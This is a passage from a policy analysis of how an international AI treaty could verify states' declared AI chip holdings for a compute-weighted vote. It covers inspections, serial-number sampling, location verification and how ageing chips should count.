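A declaration for Stargate UAE based on Epoch AI's November 2026 findings would list no installed chips. It would list the roughly 100,000 chips expected in the first phase as ordered or announced, depending on the contracts. The UAE would have to confirm from the purchase contract whether G42 owns the chips, name the company that controls which jobs run on them, and give the length of OpenAI's lease.

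## Checking a declaration

A state that wants votes for its chips has to show where they are, so inspectors checking a declaration would mostly visit sites the state has disclosed. Finding undeclared chips is much harder. Hidden chips threaten the halt but earn their holder no votes, so members could trust the vote count before they could be sure that nobody was training in secret.

### Production and sales records

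The members cannot have more chips than factories have made, so inspectors would start with production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate leading AI chips. Inspectors at those facilities and at the packaging plants could put the serial number of every new chip on a master list. For older chips, they would depend on the makers' records.

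The production total exposes overstatement only if the declarations add up to more than the factories made. In the invented world with 20 million H100e, China's 590,000 false H100e would bring the declared total to 20.59 million. The other members would know that a state had overstated its compute, but not which one. But if other states had left out 600,000 real H100e, the total would be 19.99 million and nothing would look wrong.

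Factory records can also list the wrong customer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. An inspector with TSMC's accounts could have counted those chips correctly but attributed them to the wrong buyers.

Invoices, shipping papers and customs records link chips to their buyers, but Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, so inspectors would need records from each company in the chain. Inspectors could also compare the chip counts and power capacity in company filings. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported 197,000 more chips and 290 megawatts more capacity at the end of 2024 than a year earlier, or 1,472 watts per added chip. Epoch AI expected about 1,454 watts, based on the power needs of Nvidia's servers. If a company inflated the same chip count by a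 quarter, its filings would show only about 1,180 watts per chip, too little to run the chips. The comparison would miss an error of a few percent, and it works only if the company has not inflated its power figure too.

### How much outsiders can already trace

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used Epoch AI's data to ask how much of the world's compute anyone can find. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them, but it had identified the facilities housing only about 15 percent. (The paper calls these "chips", but the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100 equivalents.)

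For a vote by nationality, inspectors need to know the owner's country more than the owner's name. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million chips to China without dividing them among companies, which brings the share with a known home state to about 83 percent. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That would be about 5 percent of the votes, which is enough to change the result of a close vote.

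The 15 percent figure overstates the difficulty of assigning votes by location. Epoch AI searched only for large sites, and by July 2026 its list covered about 27 percent of deployed compute. Customs data also give rough national totals without anyone having to find the buildings. Still, most of the compute in a location count would be at sites that only the host or the operator could identify at first.

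Today, outsiders could check a count of compute by the owner's nationality much better than a count by location. A treaty might reverse this, because inspectors can visit a declared site to see whether the chips are there, but they can't learn from a visit who controls the owner's parent company.

Satellites can help find undeclared sites. They reliably detect data centers above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they use the same kinds of cooling as hotels and hospitals. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every site above that size in its test data and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state trying to hide a site would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of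 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

If the world has 20 million H100e of compute, a site with 10,000 holds 0.05 percent of it, so missing one such site would hardly affect the vote. But it could matter a great deal for the halt, because chips running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days.

### Sampling serial numbers

Scher and Thiergart propose a low-tech system that governments could start now. Each country reports the data centers that house AI chips, counts the chips and keeps a registry of their owners and locations. International inspectors then visit to check that a random sample of the chips is there. If other members worry that a state could move chips between visits, they could add cameras and perimeter controls, which would show whether any chips had left the site.

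Inspectors would not need to see every chip. If a fraction f of the declared chips does not exist, and they check n chosen at random, then:

probability of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the declared chips do not exist, a sample of 60 finds at least one missing with a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. The sample needed hardly depends on how many chips the state has declared, provided it has declared many more than inspectors check. It depends mostly on the share that is false:

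| Share of declared chips that do not exist | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one missing |
|---|---|
| 19% | 15 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The first row shows China's case in the invented world, where the 590,000 false H100e it needs for a veto would make up 19 percent of its declaration. Checking 15 chips would probably expose the false claim. A false claim of 0.1 percent is much easier to hide, but it would affect the result only if the state was already very close to a threshold.

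These numbers hold only if inspectors choose from the whole declaration. If a state invented an entire data center and inspectors drew their 60 chips from the other sites, they would find nothing wrong. Because votes depend on H100e, inspectors should also give faster chips a proportionally higher chance of selection. They should confirm each chip's model as well as its serial number.

Honest declarations will contain errors, since operators replace broken chips and don't always update their records. If 1 percent of an honest state's entries are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 45 percent chance of including at least one. Inspectors who find a single missing chip should therefore check a larger sample before any penalty. In a sample of 1,000, they would expect about 10 missing chips from the honest state and about 50 from a state that had invented 5 percent of its declaration.

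The larger sample would also help set the penalty. If 50 of 1,000 sampled chips are missing, the true share of missing chips is probably between about 4 and 6 percent. The treaty could cancel votes based on that estimate, without waiting for inspectors to find every false entry.

### Timed computing tests

Seeing a chip in a rack does not prove that it works. To test that, inspectors could give each site a new calculation of known size and time the answer:

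expected time = number of operations ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip)

If 100,000 working chips need 60 minutes to finish a test calculation, 80,000 would need 75. A shortfall of 5 percent would add only about three minutes, which slow software or a faulty cable could also explain, so the test is better at finding large gaps. Inspectors should pick a calculation that has no use in training a model and that the chips can do separately, so that the site's internal network doesn't affect the result.

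Inspectors should test several sites at once. If they test on different days, a state with only 100,000 chips could declare 100,000 at each of two data centers and use the same chips to pass both tests. When the tests run simultaneously, each chip can work on only one of them, so at least one site will be slow. Testing sites in different countries at the same time would also expose two states that had claimed the same hardware.

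A correct answer shows that the computing power exists somewhere. To connect it to a particular building, inspectors have to be there or have another way to locate the chips. Nobody can test stored chips without installing them, but inspectors could pick a few at random and run them in a test server, as long as the treaty allowed this during the halt.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip can also help prove its own location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared several methods and considered signal delay the most promising. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how it works. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on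 the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a landmark server receives a chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending it a message, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away, and probably much closer, because cables and network equipment slow the signal. Inspectors can learn little from a late reply, since the chip could be far away or the network could be busy. With several landmark servers, they can narrow the chip's location to the area within range of all of them.

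According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and Nvidia would need only a firmware update to let its chips answer them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would easily distinguish the UAE from Malaysia but could not reliably distinguish Johor Bahru from Singapore, so inspectors would still have to visit sites near a border.

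The test also depends on a secret key inside the chip, which proves that the reply comes from that chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect this key well enough against the most capable governments. In late 2024 they expected secure versions to take at least two more years. That time has now passed. Developers have demonstrated the delay test on Nvidia's H100s, but this does not show that it would withstand a determined state.

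### Nvidia's tracking tool and the Chip Security Act

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying where chips are. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-center chips, and Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after delivery (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Even if all 100,000 were leading chips, they would equal only a little over 1 percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

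Nvidia has not given a start date or explained what happens to companies that refuse. Voltgrid News also reports that the chips' signed identity reports, which the tool relies on, work only on Nvidia's two newest families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Inspectors would therefore have to check much of the existing stock, including the H100s, in other ways.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some form of checking compulsory. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The department's options would include signal-delay tests and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits.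 Advance notice would also undermine a sampling scheme, because a state that knew the date could prepare for the inspection.

The chip industry has questioned whether tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report.

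The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December, but was not yet law as of December 4. Political Wire reports in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) that on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of three chip bills that includes the act. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add the group to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

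Even if the Act passes, it would cover only part of the compute that voting weights depend on. It applies to chips outside the United States, which holds more than 70 percent of the world's compute. It would cover chips already abroad only if somebody moved or transferred them. The results would also go to the American government, and China would have no reason to accept a count produced by its main rival alone. A treaty body would need access to the same data, and equivalent checks inside the United States.

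### Owners and users

Inspectors need purchase contracts, leases, loan agreements and company registers to establish who owns a chip and who is using it, because neither a serial number nor a signal-delay test shows this.

Each contract has at least two parties, so the treaty could require each of them to report it. Suppose an American company owns chips in Malaysia and leases them to a Chinese developer for four years. The owner, the tenant and the host should all report the same serial numbers and dates. If the Chinese developer reports nothing, or the American company describes the lease as a one-month rental, inspectors will know which contract to request. Comparing reports does not help if the parties all misreport the contract in the same way, but payments and tax records might still reveal the real terms.

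Company registers can identify the direct owner quickly, but tracing control through holding companies and funds may take several steps. The treaty could require a state claiming the votes to document every step up to the ultimate parent before receiving them.

Users are harder to identify because they change quickly, and one cloud can serve rivals from different countries. According to Epoch AI, Oracle's customers include OpenAI and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. If the treaty gives votes to the operator's home state, inspectors only need to confirm that the operator actually assigns the work. They could check this by asking the operator to stop a particular job or start a test while they watch.

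### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods in their study need years of research, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors on site can do much of what a secure chip would do remotely, though governments may not let them in.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that a state would have to defeat several at once. The layers combine security features inside chips, equipment outside the chips (such as network taps and power sensors), and methods that rely on people (such as whistleblower programs). One check reruns part of a declared workload to see whether it matches the operator's records. Most of these methods check what chips do, which matters more to the halt than to the vote.

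| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registry with sampled inspections | Declared chips are at the declared site | Feasible now, if states grant access |
| Signal-delay test | A chip is within a certain distance | Demonstrated, but security against states is unproven |
| Tamper-proof device beside the chip | A chip's location, and possibly its activity | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and install |
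| Partial rerun of declared work | Whether the operator's records of past work are accurate | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Sites or chips missing from a declaration | Usable now, with strong precedents |

The estimates in the last column come from Scher and Thiergart, except for the demonstration of the signal-delay test. These estimates suit a vote better than a ban on training. To allocate votes, inspectors need to know that a chip exists, works and belongs in a particular column, and a registry with inspections can establish most of that. Proving that millions of chips did no banned training over several years takes much more work.

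### Reconciling the claims

After the separate checks, inspectors would compare the declarations with the makers' master list:

unexplained compute = compute produced − compute declared − sales to non-members − unsold stock − scrapped chips

Suppose factories have produced 20 million H100e. Non-members bought 1 million, the makers and server assemblers still hold 500,000, and inspectors have confirmed that operators scrapped 300,000. The members should then have 18.2 million. If they declare 17.9 million, 300,000 are missing. If they declare 18.5 million, at least 300,000 are false or counted twice.

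Unsold stock is significant. Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025 was worth $21 billion, about 30 percent of its recent quarterly sales. CoreWeave probably held tens of thousands of chips waiting for power. If inspectors used sales figures alone, they could mistake a delivery delay for a hidden data center.

Totals can balance by accident, as in the earlier example where missing chips offset false ones, so inspectors should also match individual serial numbers:

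| Result | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| On the makers' list and in one declaration | An ordinary chip, subject to sampling |
| On the makers' list but in no declaration | Hidden, smuggled, lost or in a non-member state |
| In a declaration but not on the makers' list | Invented, copied wrongly or from an unmonitored factory |
| In two declarations | Two states have a claim, or one state's records are out of date |

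The third case is most likely to involve China, because the treaty body could monitor Chinese factories only with the government's consent. If China refused, the other members could decline to count Chinese-made chips until inspectors had tested them. China would lose votes, but the treaty body would still have no reliable figure for how many chips those factories had made.

### Company secrets and military sites

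Cloud companies don't want competitors to learn how many chips they have in each region. Sampling helps because inspectors need details of only a small number of chips. An operator could give the treaty body an encrypted list and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Inspectors would choose entries at random, and the operator would unlock only those. The treaty body could then publish national totals and keep the site figures confidential.

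Encryption in this design would prevent inspectors from searching the full list for duplicates. The operators could replace each serial number with a code that is always the same for the same chip, so a computer could find matches without displaying the numbers. But chip makers know the serial numbers and could work out the codes unless a trusted body added its own secret value to the calculation.

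Military data centers are harder to check because many have no connection to outside networks, so their chips can't answer a landmark server. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the Chip Security Act, suggests on-site audits for such sites. Governments would resist those too, but the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent. Under it, a state may cover sensitive equipment and remove papers before inspectors enter, and may ask them to choose a limited number of rooms at random.

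Inspectors could do the same with racks. A government might let them count and test 60 chips of their choice without seeing the software or the rest of the building. If it refused even that, the members could do what the MIRI draft proposes when monitoring gives too little assurance, which is to switch the hardware off and keep verifying that it stays off. A military that relied on those chips every day would probably not agree to this.

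### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips can appear in the wrong country's declaration. Epoch AI believes that most of them reached China through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. One alleged case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider whose data centers reportedly held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered from Nvidia. If Singapore based its declaration on purchase records, it would get votes for chips that might be in China. Sampling would probably reveal the gap, and so would the reconciliation if China declared the same serial numbers.

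The Chinese government may prefer not to declare smuggled chips, because doing so could expose their holders to American penalties and help investigators identify the smugglers. Omitting the chips would reduce China's voting weight, but also leave hundreds of thousands of working chips outside the halt.

Chinese companies officially own 1.12 million of the 20.2 million H100e in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, or 5.5 percent. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise China's share to about 9 percent. The upper estimate of 1.6 million would raise it to 13.5 percent, still below the 15 percent needed to block a decision that requires an 85 percent majority. The choice of majority would change China's position more than the extra votes would.

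An amnesty for smuggled chips seems better than denying votes for them, which would leave nobody with a reason to declare them. Chips that arrived before the members began negotiating would count normally if the state declared them by a deadline, and the United States would agree not to use the declaration to punish the chips' holders. Chips that arrived later would earn no votes but would still come under the halt. The United States would dislike rewarding a breach of its own law, but in return inspectors would learn where the chips are, which American export controls have not achieved.

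### Who settles disputes

Koopmanschap and Barten leave dispute settlement to later research, and Scher and Thiergart exclude enforcement from their study. A vote weighted by compute would need both, because someone has to decide what happens when a state rejects the inspectors' figure.

The members should not settle these disputes by the same weighted vote, because the largest holder would help judge its own declaration, and a coalition that wanted to lift the halt could refuse to count its opponents' chips. Giving the decision to the MIRI draft's Executive Council would raise a similar problem, since the United States and China could each veto a ruling against themselves.

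Technical experts should settle disputes about facts, such as whether 40,000 chips are in a building, because they can go back and count them. Disputes about law, such as whether an American or an Emirati company controls those chips, should go to arbitrators, who would read the contracts. The two governments could each choose one arbitrator, and those two could choose a third from another country.

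The arbitrators would also need a deadline. The International Court of Justice gave its opinion on the 1959 shipping election almost 17 months after the delegates had voted. States could not delay a halt that long for each contested data center, so the treaty would need a rule for counting chips that are still in dispute on the day of the vote. The last verified figure would be a reasonable default. A delay would hurt a state with new chips, but no state could gain votes from a claim that the arbitrators had no time to examine.

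Many disputes would not need to be settled before the vote. The treaty body could calculate the result with the contested chips counted each way. Suppose lifting the halt requires a two-thirds majority and 72 percent of the votes favor it. A dispute affecting only 2 percent of the votes would not change the outcome. If the two calculations give different outcomes, the halt should continue until the arbitrators decide, because members can lift it later but cannot undo a training run.

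## Counting ageing and broken chips

After inspectors have confirmed which chips exist, the treaty body must decide how much each one counts. A member may hold chips from 2017, chips from this year and chips that no longer work. Its share of the votes depends on the unit the treaty uses, whether chips count for less as they age, and the date of the count.

### Choosing a unit

The H100e rates a chip by its 8-bit speed. American export rules use total processing performance (TPP) instead, which the October 2023 rule in the Federal Register (2023) defines as:

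TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second across all its processing units. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

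A treaty could also count chips, or measure their memory bandwidth (how fast they move data to and from memory) or electrical power. The table compares four Nvidia chips with an H100, using Nvidia's specifications. In a chip count, each would be worth 1.

| Chip | H100e | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| A100 (2020) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
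| H20 (2024) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| GB300 (2025) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The V100 counts for twice as much under TPP as under H100e because its AI circuits have no 8-bit mode. Epoch AI rates such chips by their 16-bit speed but divides by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice the H100's 16-bit speed. A state's 100,000 V100s would therefore count as about 6,300 H100e, or 12,600 if the treaty compared both chips at 16 bits. This matters most to the many countries whose public clouds offered only V100s in the October 2023 census.

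TPP favors the newest chips because it counts the GB300's especially high speed on 4-bit numbers even if the chip's owner trains at 8 or 16 bits.

The largest differences involve the H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese buyers after the United States limited the speed of the chips Nvidia could sell them. It is slow but has more memory bandwidth than an H100. Suppose one state has 100,000 GB300s and another has 1 million H20s. The first state would have 9 percent of the votes by number of chips, 63 percent by H100e, 72 percent by TPP, 17 percent by memory bandwidth and 26 percent by power. China would have good reason to argue for bandwidth. Bandwidth is a reasonable measure for running finished models, because chips often wait for data from memory, but the vote is about training, which depends more on speed.

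Power is the easiest quantity to check from outside, because the grid operator can meter it. But a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI, and part of the difference is cooling. If the treaty counted the power of whole sites, a hot country would get more votes than a cold one for the same chips. Counting power would also reward inefficient hardware, since a V100 does about a seventh as much 8-bit-equivalent work per watt as an H100, by the figures in the table.

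Morrison Foerster explains that export officials used total computing power in the AI Diffusion Rule, rather than a simple chip count, because individual chips differ so much in size. As of August 2026, the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile required exporters of AI hardware to add up the total processing performance (TPP) of every chip in a license application, which means many companies already have the figures.

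However, the United States alone controls the definition of TPP, and it has replaced a performance unit before. Its export rules once measured computers by "composite theoretical performance", or CTP. By 2006, an interagency group had concluded that changes in computer design had made the unit outdated, according to the Federal Register (2006). CTP gave computers built from cheap, widely available processors the same rating as specialized machines that mattered more for national security.

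For a vote on training, the simplest fair unit seems to be 16-bit speed for every chip, which the MIRI draft already uses. This would remove both the V100's penalty and the GB300's bonus for 4-bit speed. Members could list each chip model's rating in an annex, so that no government could change the votes by revising a formula. The ratings would still be peak speeds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that how much of its peak a chip reaches depends on the program, data delivery and cooling, but a treaty body could not measure those for every site.

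### When age changes the vote

Suppose the treaty cuts the value of every chip by the same factor, d. The factor cancels out of each member's share:

(d × A) ÷ (d × A + d × B) = A ÷ (A + B)

An age discount therefore changes the votes only if some members' chips are older than others'.

Suppose A has 1 million H100e that are four years old, and B has 600,000 that are new. If chips count at nameplate performance (the maker's specification, whatever the chip's age), A has 62.5 percent of the votes. If chips lose 20 percent of their remaining value each year, A's fleet counts as 1,000,000 × 0.8^4, or 409,600 H100e, and its share falls to 40.6 percent. Under five-year straight-line depreciation, which removes a fifth of the original value each year, A's fleet counts as 200,000 H100e and its share is 25 percent.

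If neither state adds or loses chips, the three rules also behave very differently during a halt:

| Rule | A's share at the start | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nameplate performance | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 20% yearly decay | 40.6% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Five-year straight line | 25% | 0% | No result |

With 20 percent decay, both fleets lose the same fraction every year, so the shares stay as they were when the halt began. With straight-line depreciation, A's chips reach zero after a year, which leaves B with all the votes. After five years B's chips reach zero too, and the formula divides zero by zero. A halt might well last that long, so straight-line depreciation is unsuitable unless it has a floor.

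Real fleets probably differ in age by less than these two. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, calculates that if chips stay in service for six years, their average age is just under two years in a fleet growing 50 percent a year and three years in a fleet of constant size. With 20 percent yearly decay, the growing fleet would keep about 68 percent of its nameplate value and the constant one about 55 percent. If China had the constant fleet in the invented world and everyone else had growing ones, its share would fall from 12.5 to about 10.3 percent. Chinese companies' share of the world's compute has been falling, which suggests that their fleet is growing more slowly and is older on average, so an age discount would probably reduce China's votes.

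Whether a discount is fair depends on what happens to chips as they age. They can break, newer chips can make them less worth running, and their owners can write them off in the accounts. These things happen at very different speeds.

### How often chips break

Recent data-center chips rarely fail permanently. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a research cluster at the University of Illinois. Delta's 848 chips from Nvidia's A100 generation logged 63,253 serious errors, but a single chip produced nearly all the errors of the most common type, and operators could clear most errors with a reset. The average machine was available 99.5 percent of the time. Only six of the 848 chips had the kind of uncorrectable memory error that can lead operators to replace a chip, and most of those errors occurred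 during initial testing.

Zeoli reports that Delta's operators replaced six cards among 448 A100s and 608 H100s, which they tracked for different periods. The annual replacement rates were 0.36 percent for the A100s and 0.82 percent for the H100s. The H100 rate is based on about two replacements in 146 days of operation, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

Some much higher figures include faults that do not permanently disable a chip. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory stopped the run 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips a year. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions, and that most memory errors need only a restart. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many failures needed vendor repair. IBM's figure is more worrying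 for a halt, because a repairable fault becomes permanent if no one can supply the part.

Old chips can also be reliable. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that ran for a year with 58 incidents, only eight of which required new hardware (five CPUs, two network cards and one V100). The builders had tested the chips and rejected weak ones first, so a random batch of old chips would probably do worse. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that operators of the French supercomputer Jean Zay run chips intensively for five to six years, then use them for lighter work for several more.

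The main evidence for fast physical decay comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that compute depreciates by 30 percent a year because Titan's chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. But in *SSH-Net* (2026), which analyzes the same machine, 4,220 of 19,319 chips (22 percent) had one of the two main types of failure over nearly seven years. A failure rate of 30 percent a year would have broken well over half the chips within three years, so GATE's figure seems too high even for Titan. It is also a poor guide to newer chips, since the replacements that Titan's operators installed in 2017 lasted longer than the originals.

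A fleet with a yearly failure rate of 1 percent would have 95 percent of its chips working after five years. If every member had that rate, the votes would not change, but they would if one member maintained its chips badly. Suppose two members start with equal fleets, and one loses 1 percent of its chips a year while the other loses 5 percent. After five years, the first would have 55 percent of their combined working compute.

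### What old chips are still worth

Developers usually stop using a chip for their largest models long before it breaks. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the last known frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was published. For the five designs it studied from the V100 onward, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Because these periods start at release, a company that buys a chip two years after its launch may have less than two years of frontier training ahead.

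Other estimates are similar or shorter. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) quotes one expert, DeStefano, who says AI chips last five to ten years before they break but have an economic life of only three to five. Another, Bader, expects them to be used to train models for 18 to 24 months and then to answer users' queries for about five more years.

These figures don't justify discounting older chips in a vote about frontier training. The H100e already accounts for most of the difference between generations, since an A100 counts for only about a third of an H100. An age discount would penalize the A100 a second time for being slower. It would also make two identical A100s count differently if one was made in 2020 and the other in 2024, even though they could train the same model equally fast.

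Rental prices support using nameplate performance alone, because customers evidently do not demand an extra discount for age. In September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and the newer B200 for $6.75, according to iNews24 (2026), a Korean outlet that cites the trading platform Ornn. The H100 cost 49 percent as much as the B200, with about 40 to 44 percent of its 8-bit speed. By Zeoli's figures, a six-year-old A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, or 37 to 57 percent of the H100's spot price, with 32 percent of its speed.

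Old chips have also held their value better than some people expected. In December 2025, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that once Nvidia's Blackwell chips became plentiful, running H100s in data centers with limited power would make no economic sense at any rental price. Zeoli reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts instead rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. iNews24 attributes a further rise in late summer to a shortage of newer chips. CoreWeave has rented out A100s, a 2020 design, under a contract that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Goedecke, a software engineer, cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. These companies have an interest in making old chips look valuable, but the signed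 contracts are stronger evidence of the chips' value than forecasts are.

However, the treaty should not base votes directly on rental prices. The H100's price in Ornn's data rose 22 percent in a month. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53, almost 30 percent above the transaction price. A count based on rents would change every week, and cloud companies could influence it through their prices.

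### Depreciation in company accounts

Companies publish a third kind of lifetime, the period over which they depreciate their servers. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes depreciation as spreading the cost of a server over its expected useful life. A treaty body could read these schedules in annual reports without inspections, but they are the weakest of the three guides to how much compute a state has.

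On January 1, 2025, Amazon and Meta changed the assumed life of their servers in opposite directions. Amazon cut the life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon attributed the change to the faster development of technology, particularly AI, in a statement quoted by the investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. The company also took about $920 million in charges in late 2024, mainly for equipment it had decided to retire early. Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which reduced its depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion (Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*). Meta has since extended the life of some servers that do not run AI to seven years, according to CTech.

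If the treaty followed these accounts, a three-year-old server would keep 40 percent of its value on a five-year schedule, 45 percent on Meta's and 50 percent on a six-year one. A company could raise its home state's voting weight by revising its estimate of how long servers last, without changing its hardware.

Investors disagree about which depreciation schedules are right. The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro considered such fears overstated (Fortune (2025)). Fortune (2026) reports that an analyst named Brightman also thinks AI hardware loses its economic value well before the end of its five or six years on the books. He calls an asset obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, operating expenses and cost of capital. That test makes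 sense for investors, but an H100 that fails it can still train a model, so it should still count toward the vote.

### If no new chips are made

A halt on AI chip production would remove most of the reasons for discounting old chips. An A100 loses value mainly because newer chips do the same work with less power and space. During a halt, the GB300 would remain the best chip available and the A100 would fall no further behind. Old chips would still work after their accounting lives ended, and they might become more valuable, as they did during the 2026 shortage.

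Of the three processes, only physical failure would still reduce a state's compute, and the size of the reduction would depend on repairs. Most of the hardware failures in the second-hand V100 cluster were in ordinary processors and network cards, which a ban on AI chips need not cover. The treaty could let factories make a small number of replacement parts under inspection. If there were no such parts and the treaty counted only working chips, a member that had stored plenty of spares would gain votes relative to one that had not.

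The fleet records come from machines in regular use, so nobody can be confident how often idle chips would fail. Cui and colleagues note that repeated heating and cooling can loosen the connection between a chip and its machine. Switching chips on only for inspections might therefore cause some faults.

Software support can also end while the hardware still works. Nvidia dropped CUDA support for the V100's generation in August 2025, eight years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired the V100s in its cloud the following month. During a halt, newly discovered security flaws in the old software might go unfixed.

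All this assumes that production really stops. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that considers a halt, asks how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip comparable to the H100. If a state made such chips in secret, others could no longer tell from its declared chips how fast it could restart training.

### Ship ages in the naval treaties

Governments between the world wars had to count ships that differed greatly in age, and they did not discount the older ones. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the replacement tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty text printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) contains no depreciation formula.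 A ton of an old battleship used up as much of the allowance as a ton of a new one, much as every chip counts in full when compute is measured by nameplate performance.

A navy could generally replace a capital ship when it reached 20 years old, and could start building the replacement three years earlier. Navies also had to wait until November 1931 to start most new capital ships. They could immediately replace a ship lost in an accident, within the tonnage limit.

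The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause in replacing capital ships through 1936 and set the ages at which smaller vessels became "over-age". The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, set the limit for submarines at 13 years. For surface ships of 3,000 to 10,000 tons, it was 16 years if construction began before 1920 and 20 years if it began from 1920 on. For smaller surface ships, it was 12 years if construction began before 1921 and 16 years if it began from 1921 on. Because these ages were fixed, nobody had to judge how useful a particular ship still was.

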